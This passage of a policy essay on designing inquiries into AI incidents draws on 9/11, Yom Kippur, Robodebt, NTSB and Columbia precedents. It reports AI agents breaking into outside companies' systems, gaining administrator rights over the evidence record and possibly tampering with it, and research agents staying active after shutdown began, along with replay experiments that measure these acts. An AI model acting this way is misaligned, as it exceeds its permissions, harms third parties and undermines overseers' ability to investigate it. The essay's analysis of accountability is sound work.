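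The main omission from METR's list is staff messages. Leaving them out makes sense for an investigation of a model's behaviour, but messages and meeting notes would be among the best evidence of who at OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July, and why. Somebody who made a bad decision may not volunteer it in an interview. Interviews can still lead to documents that nobody knew to request, as they did with the FAA.

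### Evidence holds

An evidence hold is a duty to preserve logs, model versions and messages from the moment a company learns of an incident. Without one, routine deletion can destroy the evidence. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues noted that Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if they broke its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI had also agreed with some customers to store nothing by default.

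A hold can't help if the logs are gone before anybody notices the incident. Anthropic found one of its four incidents in August 2026, about seven months after it happened. It could do this because it still had the transcripts, and it then scanned about 481 million of them for further cases. If it had deleted the records of that test after 30 days, people might never have known that the model had broken into an outside system. Regulators would therefore also need to set a minimum storage period. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when agents do riskier work, which would avoid storing every ordinary conversation for years.

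Agents may also be able to tamper with the evidence. By the time OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held it. METR thought the agents probably hadn't changed or deleted messages but could not rule it out. A good evidence hold would require the company to copy records immediately to storage that its agents can't reach. The company could also record a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from the contents, so that investigators could detect later changes.

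Companies should also preserve the model, along with its settings, tools and test environment. They can do this without leaving a dangerous model in use. OpenAI encrypted its unreleased model after the Hugging Face attack, which was compatible with preserving it as evidence, but investigators would have needed a secure way to decrypt it.

Broad evidence holds reduce privacy. In May 2025, in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, the court ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this overrode its users' choices. The obligation to keep new conversations ended that September. After an AI incident, a hold limited to the models, dates and systems involved would do less harm, and investigators could widen it if they found signs of other cases.

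### Running the model again

To test whether a detail contributed to a failure, AI investigators can cut the transcript off just before the harmful action, change that detail, and let the model continue from there many times. If the change makes the harmful action much rarer, the detail probably mattered. Nobody could run a similar test on 9/11, replaying the morning with a faster warning to see whether the fighters would have reached Flight 93.

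Anthropic did this with Opus 4.7's attack on the real company. The table gives the share of replays in which the model acted against the company in any way, including just reading its public pages.

| Change to the transcript | Acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
| Added a registration record showing that the company's website was years old | About 67% |
| Added a notice on the company's system forbidding access | About 23% |
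| Added a note to the model's instructions forbidding access | 0% |

Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference, while more evidence that the company was real made almost none. This suggests that telling the model which systems it could attack might help, since none of the original instructions had done so.

Replays also helped change Anthropic's explanation of the Mythos 5 incident. In July the company had said that the model seemed to attack real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. In later replays from the point where the model committed to its plan, Anthropic added evidence that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model said the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet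 stopped it from taking its original route. Anthropic concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

Replays can also correct for luck. In a third incident, an unreleased Anthropic model recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. An inquiry with only the transcript might have praised the model's caution without learning this. Replays partly address Jervis's objection that inquiries judge decisions by how they turned out, because they show investigators how else the same situation might have ended.

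An invented example shows how an outside inquiry could use such a test. Suppose an agent breaks into another company's server during a test, and investigators suspect it did so because its task was impossible. They build a sealed copy of the test with an imitation server and run the same model 200 times under each of three conditions.

| Condition | Break-ins out of 200 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, impossible task | 60 | 30% |
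| Same task, made solvable | 10 | 5% |
| Impossible task, but the agent may report this and stop | 12 | 6% |

Making the task solvable cuts the break-in rate from 30% to 5%. The margin of error on that 25-point drop is about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If the rate had fallen only to 28%, the investigators would have had to look for another main cause. Letting the agent stop, the third condition, works almost as well, so the company doesn't have to find and fix every impossible task. But 5% of agents still break in when the task is solvable, so something else must also contribute.

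However, the result might not apply to the real incident, because a model may behave differently if it correctly suspects that the sealed copy is a test. When Anthropic built full simulations of its incidents, its newer models took severely harmful actions only after saying they thought the environment was fake. Anthropic was therefore cautious about what the results meant for the real world.

Investigators may also be unable to recreate the original conditions. Outside websites change, and an incident involving 1,200 agents that exchanged messages for days would be far harder to rebuild than one agent's run. Replays that begin partway through a transcript have another weakness, because the model may continue what it was already doing. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the limits of its task immediately before a harmful action, the model stopped 90% of the time, compared with 40% when the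 reminder came three turns earlier. Investigators would get a better answer by running the replay both from the beginning and from several later points.

These experiments are most useful to an inquiry if outsiders can choose the conditions, because a company acting in good faith might still test only the explanations it has thought of. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents for eight weeks, with an optional extension, whereas METR had six days at OpenAI. METR will also be able to see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it.

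### Protecting secrets

Companies have good reasons to limit access to this material, but courts and governments already let outsiders examine secrets safely. In American patent cases, experts for one company often read another's source code on a computer with no internet connection, under a court order that limits what they can copy. Investigators of an AI failure could similarly work in a secure room at the company and run its models there, so the weights never leave the building.

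Britain used a more permanent arrangement for Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. From 2010, staff with British security clearances examined the company's products at a centre in Oxfordshire that Huawei paid for. A board led by the head of Britain's cybersecurity agency later published yearly reports on the centre. In 2018 the board warned that the centre could not yet confirm that the source code it inspected matched the software running in British networks. AI investigators could face the same problem if a company gave them a slightly different version of a model. They could check for this by comparing the model they received with a fingerprint of the weights taken when the evidence hold began.

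A standing board could save months by keeping a list of experts who already have security clearances. The 9/11 Commission (2003) could not report that its staff had the necessary clearances until July 2003, more than seven months after Congress created it.

An inquiry can write two versions of its report, a confidential one with all the evidence and a public one with the secrets removed. Somebody independent should compare them, because a company may be tempted to remove embarrassing facts along with sensitive ones. METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models is a small precedent. METR read the unredacted version and said publicly whether it thought the company's redactions were justified.

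Records can also stay secret long after the reason for protecting them has gone. The 9/11 Commission's 7,000-word summary of the president's daily briefings was still classified in February 2026, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026). When the commission closed in 2004, it asked for the widest possible release of its records, but neither it nor the National Archives had the power to declassify them. President Biden ordered a review in 2021, and the agencies had still not finished it. A law on AI inquiries could avoid this by setting a release date for the confidential report and requiring the company to persuade a judge to keep any part secret for longer. Two or three years might be long enough to protect most commercial secrets.

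## Assigning blame or learning lessons

Documents often show what people did but not why, so most inquiries also depend on what witnesses are willing to tell them. A witness who expects to lose a job or go to prison has good reason to say little. But if an inquiry promises that nobody will be punished, the public may conclude that it exists to protect the people in charge.

### Generals and ministers after the Yom Kippur War

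On 18 November 1973 the Israeli cabinet asked for an investigation of the intelligence Israel had received in the days before the war, of how "military and civilian bodies" had assessed it and acted on it, and of the army's readiness and first battles. In its first report, on 1 April 1974, the Agranat Commission (1974) put the main responsibility on Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, and Arye Shalev, who ran its research. They had clung to a fixed assumption about when Egypt would attack. Zeira had also promised the army enough warning to call up its reserves, and the commissioners found no grounds for that promise.

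The commissioners also held the chief of staff, David Elazar, personally responsible. They thought he should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of the week before the war and a large one by the morning of 5 October, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. They recommended that all three men lose their posts, including Zeira, who they noted had testified "very frankly". That recommendation can't have encouraged officers to testify frankly at later inquiries.

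The commissioners judged ministers only on what they had personally done. They decided that, by this standard, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan did not have to order any precautions beyond those his generals recommended. They praised Golda Meir for ordering full mobilisation on the morning of the attack. They did not think it was their job to decide whether ministers should answer to parliament for their subordinates' failures.

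The Israel State Archives reports that Elazar told the cabinet the commission "did not treat us according to the same criteria". His complaint was fair, because he too had relied on Zeira's assessment, but the commissioners expected him, and not Dayan, to see past it. A professional soldier can reasonably be held to a higher standard than a politician, but Dayan was himself a former chief of staff. The commission's standard also means that a minister with bad advisers can hardly ever be at fault. An AI company's executives could use the same defence if their staff had told them that a test was safe to continue.

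Yitzhak Rabin, then labour minister, asked whether the cabinet could send the report back, because the commissioners had avoided part of their task. The cabinet's resolution mentioned civilian bodies, so the commissioners could probably have said more about ministers. Elazar also felt he never had a proper chance to defend himself. The warning letters that delayed Chilcot's report are meant to prevent this kind of unfairness.

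Many Israelis could not understand why Elazar had to go and Dayan did not. The report strengthened a protest movement led by Motti Ashkenazi, a reserve officer, and on 10 April Meir resigned, which brought down the government. A fierce argument within her party over Dayan may also have influenced her decision. The public had forced out the leaders the commissioners declined to judge, but it never got an official account of what those leaders had done wrong.

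### Nobody to blame for 9/11 or Iraq

The 9/11 Commission chose not to assign individual blame, which probably made it easier for its members to agree. But Congress's earlier joint inquiry had asked the CIA's inspector general to find out whether any officers should be rewarded for their work before the attacks or held accountable for doing it poorly.

The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) found no lawbreaking or misconduct, but it found work below a reasonable professional standard. In December 1998, the CIA's director, George Tenet, wrote that "we are at war" with al-Qaeda and that he wanted no resources spared. Neither he nor his deputy then produced a full plan for the intelligence agencies, and managers moved money from counterterrorism to other uses.

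The inspector general's team took a sensible approach to the CIA's failure to put the future hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar on a watch list. It attributed the failure to overwork, unclear duties and mismanagement, rather than singling out any of the dozens of people who had read the cables about him. But it wrote that a systemic failure "should not absolve responsible officials from accountability". It recommended that a board of outsiders review the performance of the two successive heads of the Counterterrorist Center and of Tenet, whom President Bush had awarded the Presidential Medal of Freedom six months earlier.

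Porter Goss had helped request this review as a member of Congress, but as CIA director he refused to set up the board. In *Statement on CIA Office of the Inspector General Report*, Goss (2005) argued that the officers were "stars" whom the agency had asked to take on tough assignments with too little time and money. He thought singling them out would teach junior officers not to take risks. His successor, Michael Hayden, upheld the decision, and he published the report's summary only because Congress required it by law. In *CIA Director's Statement on the Release of the 9/11 IG Report*, Hayden (2007) warned that publication could make people less candid with the inspector general. The Washington Times (2007) reported complaints from leaders in Congress that the CIA had not rebuked a single employee.

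Goss's argument about risk doesn't fit the findings well. The inspector general mostly criticised managers for failing to do things such as make a plan or check that staff used the watch list, and few of these failures were bold risks that went wrong. Refusing the board also denied the officers a formal chance to clear their names. Hayden's worry about candour is more convincing, though he offered no evidence that anybody had become less candid.

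In Britain, Lord Butler openly defended John Scarlett, the official most exposed to criticism over Iraq. Scarlett had chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assessed Iraq's weapons, and had been in charge of drafting the government's public dossier on them. By the time Butler reported in July 2004, the government had chosen Scarlett as the next head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. Butler's committee wrote that it hoped Scarlett would still take the job, and Butler described the failings as collective. Scarlett led MI6 until 2009.

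If the failings really were collective, sacking one man would have been unfair and might have persuaded others that the problem was solved. Britain also adopted some of Butler's main reforms without punishing anyone. But the lack of punishment gave people who already thought the review was too narrow another reason to distrust it.

### How the NTSB separates safety from liability

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates the causes of accidents and leaves legal liability to the courts. Under *49 C.F.R. § 831.4* (2017), it does not investigate "for the purpose of determining the rights, liabilities, or blame" of anyone. Title 49 of the U.S. Code bars the use of the board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages.

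Victims can still sue. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 835.2 Definitions* (2010) distinguishes the board's report, which gives its view of the probable cause, from the investigator's factual report. Lawyers can generally use the factual report but must prove the cause with their own experts. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a dispute over this boundary, in which a judge excluded a board report although one side argued that factual information from an investigation was admissible.

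Two details of the law could be useful for AI. If the board has not published a cockpit recording, a judge can give it to the lawyers in a case only if they need it for a fair trial, and must limit who hears it. A court could treat an AI agent's transcripts the same way when they contain trade secrets or customers' data. The law also punishes people who hide evidence, with up to ten years in prison for anyone who knowingly conceals part of a crashed aircraft.

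The board can still criticise a company, as it did Boeing after the Alaska Airlines accident. Its approach also doesn't remove all of workers' fear of speaking. In March 2024 the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that focusing on the names of individual factory workers could discourage them from talking to investigators, and she told her staff to protect their identities. The ban on using the board's reports covers only lawsuits for damages, so a worker could still worry about prosecutors or an angry employer.

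### Robodebt's sealed chapter

An Australian inquiry tried to separate the two tasks another way, by publishing its lessons and sealing its referrals of individuals. From 2015 to 2019 the government used an automated scheme, Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. The scheme took a person's income for a year from tax records, divided it evenly between 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. Suppose somebody earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. The scheme would count $1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those with no work, and the government would demand money back unless the person could prove otherwise.

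This was unlawful, and people linked the scheme to several suicides. The government recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). The former judge Catherine Holmes led a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of inquiry, which reported in July 2023. She asked the government to keep one chapter sealed to avoid prejudicing any later trial or lawsuit. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes what happened to six of the people she referred.

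| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Holmes referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison |
| April 2024 | The commission decided to take no action |
| October 2024 | Its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and recommended a fresh decision |
| February 2025 | An independent former judge, Geoffrey Nettle, decided that the commission should investigate all six |
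| March 2026 | The commission found serious corrupt conduct by two officials, cleared the other four, including Morrison, and referred nobody for prosecution |

One of the two officials, Mark Withnell, had misled another department about whether the scheme would use averaging. The other, Serena Wilson, had misled the ombudsman, who was investigating complaints about the scheme. In private hearings at the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Withnell admitted that he had written the changes that disguised the averaging, and Wilson admitted that she had probably left a damaging piece of legal advice out of a reply to the ombudsman. But prosecutors can't use what they said there, and the investigators did not think there was enough other evidence to convict them. Their testimony to the royal commission could be used in court, but it did not contain enough for a conviction.

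The two people may have admitted these things only because their evidence was protected, meaning that the law barred its use against them. If so, Australia got a more accurate account without losing a conviction it would otherwise have won. The case is some of the best evidence here that protection makes witnesses more candid, but it isn't conclusive, because the second investigators could also use everything the first had found when questioning the two people.

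The public waited two years and eight months to read the sealed chapter, and the six referrals in it led to no criminal trial. By 2026 the government had already carried out Holmes's recommendations on how departments prepare budget proposals and respond to the ombudsman, and the anti-corruption investigators saw no need to add any. Sealing the referrals seems to have worked well for learning but badly for accountability. A law could limit the delay by requiring a judge's approval to keep referrals sealed for more than, say, a year.

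A separate employment investigation was faster. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Only four still worked in the public service and could face penalties such as fines or demotion. The commissioner, Gordon de Brouwer, named two former heads of the department that ran Robodebt but kept the other ten anonymous. He argued that fear of being named could make people less cooperative in the several hundred other conduct investigations each year. But he also argued that the public needed to know the most powerful officials were accountable. When Hayden released the CIA summary, he also removed the identities of officers below the head of a centre. Naming only senior people seems a good rule for AI inquiries too, because it keeps attention on those who could have changed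 the system.

Morrison was the minister responsible for social services when the cabinet approved the scheme. Holmes thought he had allowed the cabinet to be misled, but the second investigation blamed the departments for his failure to see that the advice was misleading. Like Dayan, Morrison avoided blame because his officials had advised him badly. Felicity de Somerville, who lost $11,500 to the scheme, called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising". The Greens complained that its "architects" had "walked away scot-free", according to The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026).

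### "Rogue agents" and the people who ran them

With AI, companies can also blame the machine. Nguyen and colleagues object to calling OpenAI's agents "rogue" or "misaligned" because these words suggest that nobody was in charge. They want investigators to talk about "AI model hazards", by which they mean ordinary failures of technical and operational safeguards for which a company can be liable. OpenAI's managers set the agents' goals and limits, and OpenAI acknowledges in its report that it deliberately loosened its rules for some tests. OpenAI confirmed on 20 July that its models were involved, then took three days to shut down the research models. It found a last active copy on 29 July.

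Stephanie Nguyen and Erie Meyer, both former chief technologists at American consumer protection agencies, unsurprisingly start with the company's conduct. They are right that a model can't be held responsible in place of the people who deployed it. Calling an agent "rogue" also does little to explain an incident, since the word could describe an agent that misunderstood its instructions or one that ignored them.

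But they go too far if they mean that investigators can learn little from asking why a model behaved as it did. METR's team and OpenAI disagreed about the agents' motives, and their explanations suggest different fixes. In the Alaska Airlines case, investigators had to find that bolts were missing before they could ask how Boeing's management had let that happen. An AI inquiry can similarly begin with the agent's actions, as long as its terms of reference require it to go on to examine the decisions behind them.

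### Will lawsuits end voluntary disclosure?

Lawsuits and prosecutions could make companies stop volunteering information. OpenAI's August report lists several warnings that the company's staff missed or misjudged, and a lawyer suing the company could use that list to find its mistakes. A company that expects this may disclose only what the law requires, and its staff may stop putting their concerns in writing.

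So far there is little sign of this. OpenAI published its report three weeks after 15 attorneys general had told it to preserve evidence, and it was still notifying affected organisations in the autumn. But it's too early to be confident, because courts have not yet made any AI company pay heavily for an incident it disclosed voluntarily, and nobody outside the companies can count the incidents they kept secret.

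Aviation offers better evidence that protection encourages reporting. In 1975 the FAA began inviting pilots and others to report their own mistakes, but many distrusted a regulator that could also punish them. Since 1976 NASA has collected the reports instead, and it removes the names. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. People have since sent in more than two million reports. That number suggests that people will report mistakes to a body that can't punish them, though it doesn't prove that the reports made flying safer.

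AI companies have far more money than pilots and can hide far more, so it would make sense to protect employees more than their employers. An inquiry could bar the use of an employee's statement against that employee, except in a case about lying or destroying evidence. It could also keep its own conclusions out of damages suits, as the NTSB does. Logs, messages and other original records should stay available to courts. Otherwise a company could keep an embarrassing document out of court by handing it to the inquiry.

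### Whistleblowers

Some of the most useful witnesses speak up before an inquiry begins. De Brouwer found that front-line and junior staff had properly raised concerns about Robodebt but their seniors had not listened. One finding against Kathryn Campbell, a former head of the department, was that she had not responded adequately to some whistleblowers' complaints in early 2017, more than two years before the scheme stopped.

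Nguyen and colleagues call it "telling" that OpenAI has fired three researchers who raised alarms about its internal processes. The dismissals alone don't show that the company retaliated, but they may frighten other staff whatever the reason for them. An inquiry should therefore be able to interview current and former employees without the company's lawyers present, and to override confidentiality agreements that would stop them from talking. California's SB 53 already forbids large AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting catastrophic risks. But it mainly covers people whose job is to assess or manage those risks, and an engineer on another team could be the first to notice an AI agent on a system where it shouldn't be.

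### Which proceedings should come first

The public may wait years for safety lessons if prosecutors always go first, but an inquiry that goes first can ruin a prosecution. In 1987 Congress gave Oliver North, a White House aide, immunity for his televised testimony about the secret sale of arms to Iran. A jury convicted him in 1989, but an appeals court set the convictions aside because his immunised testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. The independent prosecutor, Lawrence Walsh, had foreseen this danger and sealed evidence before North testified, but that didn't save the convictions.

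For most AI incidents, the inquiry should probably go before any prosecution, because few are likely to involve a serious crime by a particular person. Prosecutors could take their own copy of the records as soon as the evidence hold begins, and the inquiry could then interview staff in private and under protection. If prosecutors already have good reason to suspect somebody of a crime, the inquiry should not compel that person to testify until prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. It would lose that person's account, but it could still publish what it learned from the logs, the model and everyone else's evidence.

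## Findings about organisational culture

Punishing a few people does little good if everyone around them made the same assumptions. Many inquiries therefore end with a cultural finding, which says that shared habits and assumptions in the organisation helped cause the failure. Such findings are often true, but it can be hard to see how to act on them. An organisation can't drop an assumption by a set date, as it might open a new office, and the people who have to correct the assumption are usually the ones who held it.

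### "The conception" and its remedies

The Agranat Commission's best-known finding concerned a belief that Israelis call "the conception". Before the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence thought Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel and cripple its air force, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. This wasn't foolish, because Israel had good information that the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, had once thought this way. But in late 1972 Sadat decided to fight a limited war without waiting for the weapons, and a year later Israeli analysts were still explaining his preparations as an exercise.

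To give military intelligence some competition after the war, Israel set up research departments in the Mossad, the foreign ministry and the Shin Bet, and the army's regional commands began writing their own assessments. Military intelligence also created a devil's advocate unit called Ipcha Mistabra, which is Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is likely".

*Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007), by Kuperwasser, who ran military intelligence's research division until 2006, describes a unit of experienced officers whom the analysts respected. They wrote papers attacking the division's conclusions and sent them straight to the head of military intelligence and other senior decision-makers. They also wrote about disasters that nobody expected, to explore what would happen if the usual assumptions were wrong. Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo disputing their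 own department's view. Few did, and Kuperwasser suggests this may be because official assessments already reflected their opinions. Another possible reason is that a junior officer gains little by contradicting the department in writing.

The rival research bodies never really competed with military intelligence. Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, blames inertia, opposition from military intelligence and politicians' lack of interest. The devil's advocate unit survived, with ups and downs. *Intelligence Supervision*, a review by the Israeli think tank INSS of a book on the unit's history, reports that the unit was most effective when the head of military intelligence trusted the person running it. So the unit depended on the goodwill of the organisation it was supposed to challenge. It was also tiny compared with the research division, and attempts to copy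 it in the Mossad and the Shin Bet failed.

American intelligence had missed the 1973 attack too, and the CIA's director, William Colby, wanted an "automatic challenge" to any consensus. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil’s Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, reports that Colby's staff spent most of a year on a proposal and found that most of the managers they interviewed disliked the idea. One official asked what policymakers could do, other than worry, with a dissent that analysts had no reason to think correct. The staff also found that managers preferred the options "least likely to have a real impact". The agencies did not create a body to provide this challenge at the time, although the episode influenced the "Red Cell" that the CIA set up after 9/11.

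### The same mistake in 2023

Almost exactly fifty years after the Yom Kippur War, Hamas surprised Israel. In February 2025 the army released a summary of its own inquiry, in which it admitted a "fundamental misunderstanding" of Hamas, according to NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). Officers had assumed that Hamas was busy governing Gaza and neither wanted nor was preparing for a large war. They expected rockets and trusted their intelligence and the border barrier to prevent a large invasion. But the army had designed the barrier to control protests and stop small raids, as Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025) reports.

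There was plenty of evidence against this belief. In April 2022, military intelligence obtained Hamas's plan for a mass attack, which it called "Jericho Wall", according to *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024), a scholarly article on the failure. The officers who read the plan thought it was beyond Hamas's abilities. About six weeks before the attack, soldiers watching the border saw that Hamas had built an exact replica of an Israeli armed observation post and was practising drone attacks on it. A sergeant in military intelligence warned that the plan was no longer only on paper. A lieutenant colonel replied to the sergeant's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me", according to a study by IDA, an American defence research institute.

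The devil's advocate unit also did its job, according to its head. In a letter he wrote after the attack, reported in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, he says he sent two papers to senior decision-makers in the army and the government in September 2023 challenging the belief that Hamas wanted quiet, and made the same argument at two meetings that month. The papers should make his account easy to check.

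In November 2025 a committee of experts under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, finished reviewing 25 of the Israeli army's internal investigations into the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It named six main causes of the army's failure, including a "flawed organizational and operational culture", according to Israel National News. All Israel News reports that the army's earlier investigations had not dealt with culture. The committee also concluded that the army had enough good intelligence to raise the alarm.

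### Did the lesson fade, or was there no cure?

One explanation is that Israel forgot what it had learned in 1973. By 2023 nobody who had served in that war was still in uniform. The army's inquiry found that intelligence staff had become less familiar with the enemy's language, religion and history. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports that Roni Numa, a retired general investigating how the army handled the Jericho Wall plan, was shocked that serious people in some units had thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who understood Arabic and the culture. Zvi Zamir, who led the Mossad in 1973, had warned in a 2011 book that Israel had not learned the lessons of that war and was likely to suffer similar disasters.

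The other explanation is that no procedure can remove this kind of error. Roll notes that in 1973 one agency was solely responsible for assessing Egypt and Syria, whereas by 2023 military intelligence shared responsibility for Gaza with the Shin Bet. Both agencies missed the attack. Two agencies can share an assumption as easily as two departments can, especially if the prime minister shares it too. No change to the army's procedures could have fixed the political problem described in *Bringing Politics Back In*, which argues that Netanyahu and his far-right partners had no incentive to question the belief that Hamas was deterred, because it suited their plans for the West Bank.

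The second explanation fits the evidence better, since the unit that Israel created to challenge fixed beliefs challenged this one in time. But the evidence doesn't show that every procedure would fail. This unit was particularly weak because its job was to disagree, and readers learn little from a conclusion if they know the unit would have argued it whatever the facts. The unit head's case, as he later summarised it, also relied on regional diplomacy rather than the attack plan in the army's files. Nobody who rejected his argument had to explain why.

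A stronger procedure would require people who hold a belief to say in advance what would change their minds. The retired general Itai Brun, who took over military intelligence's research division soon after the attack, told senior officers that there is nothing wrong with a conception in itself, according to Ynetnews' *IDF chief gathers senior officers to reassess intelligence ‘conceptions’*. The hard part is noticing when the facts no longer support it. The officers who dismissed Jericho Wall in 2022 could have listed the signs that Hamas was becoming able to carry it out, such as rehearsals against a copy of an Israeli post. The soldiers' reports would then have forced them to re-examine the plan. However, the right signs are easy to choose in hindsight, and the officers might have listed the wrong ones. The army's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, concluded instead that the army must be able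 to repel a surprise attack without any warning.

It is too early to say whether the Turgeman committee's finding will change the army, but the first signs are not encouraging. Israel National News reports that the army has doubled the number of intelligence officers in each battalion, but intelligence officials concede that they still need a fundamental change of mindset. Dozens of intelligence reservists have complained to the State Comptroller that the army still stifles dissent, according to Ynetnews' *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability*. When Zamir's generals met to discuss the committee's lessons, they spent little time on the erosion of "operational culture and discipline", and all agreed that the situation needed immediate improvement. Numa's team had two months to report, according to Fabian's *Ex-general to lead probe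 into IDF’s handling of intel on Hamas attack*, but it was still working more than seven months later.

### "Failure of imagination" and "groupthink"

The two best-known American findings about organisational culture are short phrases. The 9/11 Commission wrote that the most important failure was one of imagination. The Senate Intelligence Committee, in its July 2004 report on Iraq, blamed "groupthink" for the agencies' belief that Saddam Hussein had active weapons programmes.

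Jervis thought the Senate committee had misused the word "groupthink". The psychologist Irving Janis popularised it in the 1970s to describe how members of small, close-knit groups suppress their doubts to stay united. The analysts who were wrong about Iraq worked in many offices and agencies, and the senators did not show that such groups had formed. Jervis thought most analysts agreed because the belief was plausible and fitted what they knew of Saddam's past. If people are hiding their doubts, a manager should make it safer to speak, but if they have no doubts, the manager needs to get them to ask what evidence they would expect to see if they were wrong, and whether anybody has looked for it.

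The label "failure of imagination" can also be misleading. Before the September 11 attacks, some officials had imagined the use of planes as weapons. In 1995 a captured terrorist in the Philippines told investigators about an idea to crash one into the CIA's headquarters. Inbar applies the same label to the Hamas attack in *Examining the failures of Israel’s intelligence on October 7*, but the army already had Hamas's plan in its files.

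Elsewhere in its report, the 9/11 Commission more usefully found that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had never analysed how terrorists might use a hijacked plane as a weapon, or worked out which warning signs might precede such an attack, such as a terrorist training to fly large jets. A manager can assign those tasks, and an inspector can check them. However, Stephen Marrin, a former CIA analyst, doubts that better intelligence would have been enough. In the collection by Immerman and colleagues, he argues that the problem lay more with policy, or with the link between analysts and policymakers.

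Congress tried to reduce groupthink and other biases in the intelligence agencies' culture through training, well before anybody knew whether it worked. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018) notes that the 2004 intelligence reform law required agencies to use "structured analytic techniques", such as listing rival explanations and comparing each one with the evidence. Intelligence veterans had improvised many of these methods. In 2019 Mandeep Dhami and colleagues tested the best-known technique on 50 intelligence analysts and found only mixed evidence that it reduced bias.

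### What the Columbia board did differently

The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* also blamed culture. It wrote that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam that broke the wing. But it went on to describe what people had done and why.

Engineers made three requests for pictures of the damaged wing while the shuttle was in orbit, and none of the requests produced any. Managers expected the engineers to prove that the damage was dangerous, when NASA was supposed to require proof that a flight was safe. The board connected this behaviour to several pressures:

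- *Schedule.* NASA had promised to launch a key section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. Headquarters gave managers a screensaver that counted down to the date.
- *Budget.* The shuttle programme had lost about 40% of its purchasing power over the previous decade.
- *Reporting lines.* The manager who chaired the mission meetings was also due to help prepare the next flight, which a serious foam problem would have delayed. Safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their funding.

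The third pressure had persisted after an earlier inquiry. After the *Challenger* accident in 1986, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office. NASA created one at headquarters, but much of the safety work at its centres still relied on money from the programmes that the staff were checking. The *Columbia* board therefore recommended a technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, that would have no responsibility for schedules or costs and would decide whether a programme could waive a safety requirement. It also wanted NASA to report to Congress each year on the reorganisation.

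Some evidence suggests that behaviour changed. In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety formally recorded that they opposed launching the shuttle *Discovery*, because foam might still break off the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. People can disagree with his decision, but this time the objections reached the administrator in writing before the launch.

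The safety record is weaker evidence than it looks. Two shuttles were lost in the first 113 flights. The programme then flew 22 more times without a crew death before it ended in 2011. If the risk had stayed exactly the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been (111/113)²², or about 68%.

### Microsoft after 2024

The closest corporate example is the Cyber Safety Review Board's April 2024 report on Microsoft. Chinese hackers had used a stolen Microsoft key to read American officials' email, taking about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and said it required an overhaul.

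Several facts supported the finding. The key the hackers obtained dated from 2016. Microsoft had been replacing such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process caused a major outage. The State Department noticed the break-in before Microsoft did. Microsoft had published a theory about how the hackers got the key, then left it uncorrected for months after concluding that it was probably wrong. The board recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors publish a plan with deadlines, and consider delaying new features until security had improved.

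Microsoft accepted the criticism. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff in May 2024 to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. From that July, a third of the individual-performance portion of top executives' bonuses depended on security. The company also made security part of every employee's performance review.

The change in pay was small. Nadella asked for a lower cash bonus for the year to June 2024 and got $5.2 million, about half of what he would otherwise have received. But his total pay rose by 63% to $79.1 million, because most of it was in shares. An executive with that much stock still has a strong reason to care about new products and sales.

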